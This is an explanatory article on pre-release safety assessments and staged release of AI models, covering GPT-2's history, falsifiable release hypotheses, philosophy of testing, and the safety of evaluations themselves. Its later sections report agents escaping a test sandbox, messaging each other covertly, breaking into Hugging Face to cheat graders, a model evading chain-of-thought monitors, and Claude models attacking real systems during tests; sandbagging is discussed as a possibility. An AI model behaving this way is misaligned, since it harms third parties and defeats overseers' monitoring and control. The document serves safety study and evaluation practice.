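# Pre-release safety assessments of AI models and their use in staged release

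## What is assessed before release, and what releasing in stages means

A pre-release safety assessment is a developer's judgement of what harm an AI model would cause if released to outside users, together with the evidence for that judgement. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and also describes its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and limiting who has access.

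Developers often use a staged release, making a model available in steps and learning from each step before taking the next. Tests can't cover everything that outside users will try, so the decision to release depends partly on a forecast. A small first step lets the developer check that forecast while few people are using the model.

### From training to general access

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that seven developers described their release stages. Developers usually release a model first to their own staff (internal deployment), then to trusted outside testers, then in certain products or countries, and finally to everyone. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, roughly followed this sequence.

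OpenAI began making safety decisions about Astra while the model was still in training. After agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had no part in the break-in, but some of its training runs were among those paused. OpenAI later concluded from tests that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required protections. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while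 it strengthened its safeguards.

Astra's first users were OpenAI's staff. A model often has more freedom during internal deployment than it will have outside the company, even though the developer knows every user. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model edit experimental code or launch training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model acts as its developer intends) that could block internal use, followed by a restricted period before the model became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI says this experience shaped the monitoring it later applied to outside users. Internal use probably taught the company less about deliberate misuse, because employees have little reason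 to attempt it.

Outside access began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days, that business customers would need an administrator to enable access, and that vetted security teams would get a less restrictive version in the following weeks.

Apart from that administrator's switch, the developer makes all of these decisions, at its most senior level. Under the version of Anthropic's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer receive a report on the model's capabilities. If they decide to proceed, they share the decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,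 favours separating the people who assess a model from the people who build it in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

Outsiders have less say. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including the European Union's, require companies to give their reasons for going ahead. Some developers set out those reasons in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Having to explain a decision is still a weaker constraint than needing permission. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after unflattering findings.

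### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers work hard to get its best performance. This work, called elicitation, may include training the model further, rewriting prompts or giving it extra software tools. A low score after weak elicitation may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on pre-deployment evaluations places these tests before safeguards are added, because their purpose is to find an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

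A behavioural tendency is what a model does when it has several options. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and tested whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without production safeguards, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post gave 48% for Sol on a test described in much the same terms, so the exact figure may depend on the set-up. Tendencies are harder to establish than capabilities, because one success proves that a model can do something, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that it will always behave well. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

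Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's protections work. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These figures cover the models' own refusals, not the further protection from classifiers that check for abuse and monitors that can stop a task. The Forum's brief calls for repeating safeguard tests whenever the developer trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system, because these changes can invalidate earlier results.

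For a weak model, the capability result may be enough to judge it safe to release, because a model that cannot write an exploit won't do so for any user. Astra can write exploits, so OpenAI's judgement that it was safe to release had to rest on its tendencies and safeguards. Capability affects these too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. The monitors are a backup in case the tests of tendency were wrong, and they are less reliable when the model is more capable.

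### GPT-2 and the origin of the term

The phrase "staged release" dates from GPT-2, a far weaker model than today's, which wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full version because the company feared people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, which differed in their number of parameters, the values a model acquires in training. Anyone who has these values, also called weights, can run or retrain the model without the developer.

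In February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again after six months. An update in May introduced the term "staged release", defined as the gradual release of a family of models over time. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's stance. The stages are listed below in order, with OpenAI's later corrected parameter counts.

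| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper and sampling code | No score |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First report on the process and a model agreement for sharing with partners | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector and updated report | 6.91 |

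*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's fullest account of its aims. The nine-month staged release gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, and to use findings from a smaller version when deciding what to do with a larger one. Meanwhile, other researchers could work on countermeasures, and the public could get used to trusting text a little less. OpenAI also recruited four research partners to study the larger versions before their public release.

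The credibility scores in the table come from one of those partners, a Cornell University team that surveyed people's reactions to text from three of the four versions. The score rose by 0.65 from the 355-million to the 774-million version, but by only 0.19 from there to the full model. OpenAI gave the small second gain as a reason to release. But terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could generate propaganda for four ideologies after further training on extremist texts. OpenAI's detector also recognised text from the full model only about 95% of the time, whereas in August OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

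OpenAI watched public forums for misuse and saw some discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was building tools for either. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it is weak evidence about governments or sophisticated criminal groups, whose work is much harder to observe.

It is hard to tell what result would have stopped the process. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan for the largest one, but it did not say how bad either would have to be. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though the Middlebury finding was unfavourable and the detector fell short.

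Replication had reduced what OpenAI could achieve by waiting. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could replicate many of the original results for about $50,000 in cloud computing. They released their 1.5-billion-parameter model that month, arguing that such models were the best available way to recognise machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a replica but did not release it, explaining in an *Addendum* that someone might use it as a shortcut to a more powerful model.

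Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. Other developers had released larger models by November, so not much risk depended on OpenAI's final step, which it took mainly to provide a test case of a full staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had told MIT Technology Review in August that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate but might set a precedent. Training a model of GPT-2's class has since become much cheaper, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost at around $20.

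### Staging when the model stays with the developer

Each stage of GPT-2's release was a model that anyone could download. Many of today's leading models stay on the developer's servers, and people use them over the internet through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can monitor use, adjust the safeguards and withdraw access, so a stage no longer has to be a smaller model. In *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman observed that the term has no precise definition in this setting. A developer might start by releasing a weaker version, admitting only a small number of users, or leaving out some functions or applications, such as fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on a customer's own data.

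Astra's launch limited access by both user and function, since only a few testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic also divided access by function when it released one model in two forms in 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Staged release can also mean making a model more open in steps. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing the research first, then offering an API, and releasing the weights last.

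The pace has also changed. GPT-2's steps were about three months apart, while Astra's paying users were due to get access only days after the first organisations. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research into a system's effects on society takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A few days can expose a broken safeguard or a flood of false alarms, but are unlikely to reveal misuse that takes longer to organise. A developer that spreads out a launch only to manage demand, and learns nothing between the steps, has not carried out a staged release in the sense defined above.

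Stein-Perlman was sceptical that staging adds much, because few releases advance far beyond what is already available and small advances hardly need a gradual release. A narrow release would seem to have little left to catch if the developer already draws out dangerous capabilities in testing, allows a margin for error, resists jailbreaks and monitors use. But Stein-Perlman added that no company appeared to be doing all of those things very well, and that staging would become more important once smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Astra's Critical rating suggests that cybersecurity is now at or near that point, so Stein-Perlman's argument now favours staging for models like Astra.

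A commenter replied that staging is indeed unnecessary when a model does little more than its predecessors and has no weakness that somewhat broader testing would find. The commenter's second point of disagreement concerned companies that publish weights immediately. A developer cannot recall published weights, so staging in this case means delaying them while people use the model through an interface that the developer controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) supports such a delay so that developers can monitor risks and adjust safeguards before full release. The delay lasts only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Stability AI tried this approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

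A developer begins each stage of a release on the basis of a claim about risk. OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its own framework. Anthropic, assessing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Neither phrase alone specifies how likely the harm may be, under what conditions of use, or over what period. What, then, does a developer claim when it says that a model is safe to release, and what would show the claim to be false?

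## Stating the safety judgement so that it can be proved wrong

A developer that calls a model safe to release is making two claims. The first, which we can call the test hypothesis, is that if the model were dangerous in a particular way, these tests would probably have shown it. The second, the release hypothesis, is that if the developer opens the model to these users, with these safeguards, for this long, harm of a certain kind will stay below a certain rate.

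Developers often treat the two hypotheses as one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing dangerous capabilities. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they assume that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. The step from failed tasks to a missing capability depends on the test hypothesis, and the step from a missing capability to safe deployment depends on the release hypothesis. The release hypothesis can fail even when the test was good, because a model that really can't write exploits may still help someone run a fraud. A release can also be harmless after a bad test, if nobody uses the capability that the evaluators missed.

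### Rewriting a vague claim

The table restates OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" as a release hypothesis about cybersecurity. The numbers and the definition of harm are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

| Field | OpenAI's phrase | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Astra | The version of Astra that OpenAI tested, with no further training |
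| Safeguards | Astra's safeguards | Refusal training, abuse classifiers and monitors that can stop a task |
| Users | Not specified | Paying ChatGPT users without special cybersecurity access |
| Tools | Not specified | The tools in the standard ChatGPT product |
| Exposure | Not specified | 30 days, with about two million conversations on computer security |
| Harm | "Severe harm" | A user breaks into a system without permission, using an exploit that Astra wrote |
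| Rate | "Sufficiently minimize" | At most one case per million of these conversations |
| Result that would refute it | Not specified | Six or more confirmed cases |

A developer that writes down its safety judgement as a hypothesis before release has a preregistered forecast to compare with what happens afterwards. The hypothesis covers only that stage of the release. Even if it holds, the developer needs a new one for a later stage with different users or tools.

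The table needs its last row because no count strictly contradicts a claim about a rate. At exactly one case per million, two million conversations would produce two cases on average. If the cases are independent, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so a developer that sees six has good reason to give up the claim. If the true rate were five per million, the chance of reaching six would be about 93%. But if it were two per million, double the limit, the chance would be only about 21%, and the developer would probably not notice that the rate was too high. These figures assume that the developer finds the cases that occur, and poor monitoring would make the claim look better supported than it is.

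The harm in the table is deliberately less than severe, because if only a catastrophe could refute the claim, the developer would learn of its mistake too late. It is better to count a smaller event that should become more common first, though this order is an assumption. Filling in this field also requires the developer to think about misuse, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

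A matching test hypothesis might be that if a skilled user could get a working exploit past these safeguards within 40 hours, there is a 95% chance that ten testers working 100 hours each would have obtained at least one. The developer can check this before release by giving the same testers several versions of the model, each with a known weakness in its safeguards, and counting how many weaknesses they find.

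### Conjectures and severe tests

The demand that a claim should be open to refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled how in 1919 he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by a certain amount, and photographs taken during an eclipse could have shown that it did not. Adler easily explained the case of a child he had never seen, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper could not think of any behaviour that Adler's theory would fail to fit. It could attribute both a man drowning a child and a man dying to save one to feelings of inferiority.

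Popper concluded that a good theory rules certain events out, and that confirmations count only when they come from a risky prediction, one that could easily have failed. By this standard, the statement that a model poses "low risk" is weak, because it fits a month without incidents and, with a little reinterpretation, a month with several. Popper also described how supporters of a failed theory rescue it by reinterpreting it afterwards. A developer can do the same by deciding after an incident that the harm was not "severe", so the developer has to define severe harm before release.

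Popper's account is less helpful about a null result, where the testers looked for harmful behaviour and did not find it. For Popper, a hypothesis that survives its tests may be true, but its survival is only a report on its past performance and doesn't entitle anyone to rely on it. A developer that releases a model does rely on it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to say when survival is a good enough reason, using an idea that she calls severity. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give two conditions for a hypothesis to pass a severe test:

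- The data agree with the hypothesis.
- If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

A null result meets the first condition almost automatically. The second is the difficult one, and it is what the test hypothesis asserts.

Mayo and Spanos illustrate the danger with a character called Ms Rosy. A test checks whether an average exceeds 12, using 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2, and raises an alarm if the sample average is above 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so there is no alarm, and Ms Rosy infers that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, a sample average above 12.3 would occur only 16% of the time, so the test had little chance of contradicting her. Her claim passes with a severity of 0.16, while the claim that the true average is at most 13 passes with a severity of 0.9997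 on the same data. A null result that is excellent evidence against a large problem can therefore be almost no evidence against a small one.

The same reasoning applies to a test in which a model never misbehaves, such as the one in which Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. Suppose that a developer made 100 independent runs and saw no attacks. If the true rate of attacks were *p*, the probability of seeing at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. For a rate of one in ten, that is more than 0.9999, so the developer can be confident that attacks are rarer than that. For a rate of one in a thousand, it is about 0.1, and the claim that attacks are rarer than one in a thousand has hardly faced a test. (How far the result should change anyone's belief depends also on how a safe model would have done, which the likelihood ratio takes into account.)

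Severity is a property of a particular claim, test and result together. Mayo and Spanos consider a good long-run record insufficient, and use an exam as an example. A high mark is good evidence that a student knows the material because a student who didn't would almost certainly have scored lower, not merely because the examiners are seldom wrong. Likewise, a developer can't justify a release only by showing that its testing process has rarely passed a dangerous model. It also needs a reason to think that this model would have done worse on this test if it were dangerous.

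The calculation above treats the 100 runs as a fair sample of what the model will do in use, but they may not be if the model can recognise a test. If it behaves well only because it has recognised the test, a thousand more runs will give the same reassuring result, and the severity will stay close to zero.

### Hidden assumptions

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem showed that such dependence on background assumptions is normal in science. One of his examples is Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce dark and light bands. The bands did not appear, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration.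 Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who assumed instead that it depends on potential energy could keep Neumann's hypothesis.

*Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) separates Duhem's claim that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together from his claim that a failed prediction does not identify which one is false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, unlike a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel of a watch.

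Suppose that testers find no sign that a model can write exploits, the developer releases it, and within weeks its users are writing exploits with it. The developer could explain this in several ways. Elicitation may have been weak, so that the testers never saw the best the model could do. The threat model, meaning the assumptions about who would attack and how, may have been wrong, with testers imagining lone amateurs when the real users were teams with their own software. Or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Each explanation lets the developer keep the rest of its method. A developer that picks one afterwards will be tempted to choose whichever problem is easiest to fix, and might work on elicitation when the real problem was sandbagging.

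Listing the assumptions beforehand makes this harder and lets the team check some of them separately. For example, OpenAI's second exploit test for Astra checked the assumption that memorised answers had not inflated the first score. That doubtful assumption lay behind an alarming result, but developers have at least as much reason to check the assumptions behind reassuring results.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would legally require such lists. They identify three assumptions behind tests of an existing model and judge all three easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm by a model acting on its own.

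| Assumption | Danger from misuse | Danger from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered all the relevant ways of causing harm | Perhaps defensible, if evaluators can find every route that attackers could; hard where the attacker may be a state | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | Perhaps defensible, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear how to defend, since a model may succeed without the skills that the proxy measures |
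| Testers brought out the model's full capability | Perhaps defensible, if testers have more access than users, such as fine-tuning or a version without safety training | Unclear how to defend, since the model may underperform on purpose or testers may not know the best methods |

The assumption about ways of causing harm can fail because nobody tests for some of them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Researchers do study these abilities outside benchmarks, but a developer that relied on benchmarks alone would have no results for them at all.

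Barnett and Thiergart count seven more assumptions that forecasts about future models need. One is that some milder ability always appears before the dangerous one. Another is that the gap between the two, measured in computing power, is wide enough for evaluators to notice the warning and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish their assumptions with a justification for each, except where publication would give attackers ideas, and outside experts would review them. Development of a high-risk system would stop unless the reviewers found the assumptions very likely to be true. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumption that testing has brought out everything a model could do on its own, so the proposal, read strictly, would halt work on any model that might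 be dangerous in that way. A developer could reject that conclusion and still accept the duty to publish its assumptions, which takes little effort and would make its mistakes easier to trace. Barnett and Thiergart themselves would have developers run evaluations even when the assumptions are shaky, provided that nobody uses the results to argue that the system is safe.

A list of assumptions can stop a developer from discovering, only after an incident, that its safety judgement depended on something its own staff had doubted all along. No such list will be complete. Duhem remarked that Wiener's experiment rested on many further propositions that would take too long to enumerate, and an AI evaluation surely rests on more.

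### Who weighs the cost of a mistake

When executives judge a model "safe to release", they rely on a forecast, such as one break-in per million conversations, and decide whether that rate is acceptable. Observations after release can show that the forecast was false, but they cannot settle what rate people ought to accept. Even if the forecast is accurate, the rate may be unacceptable. Treating the whole judgement as a decision, which can be wise or hasty but not false, would leave the forecast unchecked.

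Philosophers have long disputed how cleanly the two parts separate. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they don't. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Because no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We require much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

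If Rudner is right, a safety team that writes "the model does not have this capability" has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong, whether or not it noticed. Rudner thought that scientists could not avoid such judgements but should be precise about them. For a safety team, that means stating how much evidence it requires and why. Executives should see that standard before testing starts. Otherwise, they may take the team's conclusion as plain fact when their staff have already made part of the decision for them.

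Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve value judgements, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them, and let others decide. For example, finding no active virus in a sample of polio vaccine may be enough evidence to accept that the whole batch is safe if a vet wants to inoculate monkeys, but not if a doctor wants to inoculate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everyone must fail one of them, and always applying the strictest standard fails the vet. If the scientist reports a probability instead, both can use it to make their own decisions.

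Jeffrey used an example about skating to show how a decision-maker would use the probability. Someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as not, and that a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. Weighted by likelihood, the skating counts for 4 and the soaking for −1, which sum to 3, so the person should skate. If the soaking were five times as bad, the sum would be 4 − 5 = −1 and the person should stay off, even though the ice would be just as likely to hold. In a release decision, the corresponding comparison of losses is the loss ratio.

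Staged release suits Jeffrey's division of labour. The same finding about a model may justify giving it to a few vetted security teams but not to the public, much as the same evidence might justify giving the vaccine to monkeys but not to children. At each stage, the safety team would report a probability for the release hypothesis, without ever writing "safe", and the executives would decide what probability that stage requires.

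Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that there was no satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and that textbooks state physical laws without assigning probabilities to them. He wrote that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but that they could not justify the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

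Later philosophers have been more receptive to Rudner's starting point. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts that philosophers first tried to keep values out of the justification of theories altogether, but that in the 1950s and 1960s several of them saw that they could not exclude values completely.

Rudner seems closer to the truth about a safety team's daily work. Evaluators have to decide whether a half-working exploit counts as a success, when to stop trying new prompts, and whether to discard a run that crashed. Each choice makes one kind of error more likely than another, and nobody can report all of them to the executives as probabilities. Jeffrey gives better advice about the final report. A team can follow both by reporting probabilities along with the choices that could have changed them. The executives should also set their limit before they see the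 number, so that they can't pick one it happens to meet.

### When the evidence runs out

Often a team can report only that it could not rule out a danger. A developer may then add safeguards as a precaution, without claiming that the model is dangerous. This is reasonable when the evidence is weak, as it is for some dangers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of AI, such as strategic deception. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible". Two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, and no study gave strong grounds to think its results would apply in real use.

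The low rating came mostly from flaws in the studies, not from negative findings, so it is not evidence that the danger is small. Uuk and colleagues recommend looking for better evidence. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable.

As a statement about a model, though, "we could not rule it out" is true of almost any danger, and nothing that happens after release could refute it. It becomes informative when the team also states what result would have ruled the danger out and why it did not get that result. The safeguards also need their own release hypothesis, because adding a precaution does not show that it works.

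It is harder to say how much caution is reasonable. Jeffrey discussed the minimax rule, which tells a decision-maker to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought the rule too pessimistic as a general policy because it treats nature as an intelligent opponent, and nature is not one. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes right but could not say when. It may be right when releasing an AI model if the risk comes from people who attack safeguards, since they are intelligent opponents who look for the worst case. A model that conceals its abilities would be another such opponent. Ordinary mistakes involve no opponent, so average rates are a better guide to them.

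Some developers and researchers treat the judgement as an argument and set it out in a safety case. A safety case can include both hypotheses, with the release hypothesis as its conclusion and the test hypothesis as one of its premises. Without them, even an orderly argument may end in a phrase as vague as "sufficiently minimize".

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas mainstream AI research shows what it can do. Navaie calls this an evidence-of-absence problem and, following Popper and Mayo, wants researchers to treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. On this view, a score of 99.9% matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Navaie also wants the evidence organised as a safety case, with stricter requirements where the possible harm is worse.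 The stated mission is that catastrophic failures never occur, but Navaie concedes that testing cannot establish this because the possible inputs to a general-purpose model are effectively unlimited. Evidence can support a more modest claim about the rate of failures for stated users over a stated period.

Navaie proposes that every major safety claim face at least one independent and hostile attempt to replicate it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations substantively. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but a study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%. A paper that reports a result for the first time can also rarely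 cite a replication of it. The pilot therefore supports the narrower conclusion that readers of a new safety claim usually have to rely on what its authors report.

Some tests may be too dangerous for anyone to run, whether they work for the developer or outside it. Navaie notes that it is unethical to test a system to failure when the failure might be catastrophic, and Uuk and colleagues think that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible under responsible research practices. A severe test may have to give a model real tools and a convincing target, which is risky because an evaluation has already turned into a break-in at Hugging Face.

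## Checking that the test itself is safe to run

An evaluation can cause harm before anyone reads its results, so a developer must judge whether the test is safe before running it. We can call this judgement the containment hypothesis. It has the same form as a release hypothesis and states that a particular model, run a set number of times with specified tools and controls, will harm nothing outside the test.

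A test can be more dangerous than a release in some respects, although nobody in a test is trying to misuse the model. Developers turn off many safeguards in capability tests, and in cybersecurity tests evaluators tell the model to attack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such tests also favour persistence and working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

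### Realism against containment

Testing a model with real tools on real systems is the surest way to learn what it will do with them, but the test may cause the harm it was meant to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during cybersecurity testing. The model, running without its cyber safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions online. A sealed test might not have revealed this behaviour, but the Institute discovered it only because it happened on the live internet.

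In a sealed test, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with copies or imitations of the systems it would meet outside. Testers lose more information this way in tests of tendency (what a model would do) than in tests of capability (what it can do). A copy of a program is usually enough to test whether a model can exploit a flaw in it. But to test whether the model would leave a real company's systems alone, testers need it to believe the company is real, and a capable model may notice that it isn't.

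Before July 2026, OpenAI's sandboxes restricted direct connections to the internet, but many let models install software through an internal service that had internet access. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that these controls balanced "security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evaluation that led to the break-in was ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit software flaws and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and its first disclosure called the test environment "highly isolated" (OpenAI, 2026). The models still got out by finding previously unknown flaws in the software-installation service.

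The containment hypothesis also depended on agents with separate tasks working separately, but they used the same service to leave one another messages and pooled what they found. Someone also had to notice trouble in time, and the monitors that read models' chains of thought did not run on these tests.

Once online, the agents went looking for answers to the test, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems to find them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got them.

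OpenAI had evidence against its containment hypothesis well before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the installation service offline. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the models were back on the internet the next day. Closing those routes was weak evidence of safety, because the models had just shown they could find routes OpenAI did not know about.

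Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems. The investigation found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and by 20 July the two companies had concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

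OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed missing safeguards, a poor response to early signs, and training that had rewarded cheating. It also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the monitors would do in the next incident, because OpenAI had used the investigation to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. For the outside check, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of only six days.

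### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Between July and September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models did not have to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open. The prompts told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was the containment hypothesis, and neither company knew it was false.

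| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not studied this case in the same depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of customer or business records | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
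| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three of the cases within a day or so. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything. The review missed a group of transcripts, so Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January, only in August, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

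The first three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. A short trial without incident is therefore poor evidence that a large batch of tests is safe. Checking directly whether the sandbox could reach the internet would have been quicker and far more informative.

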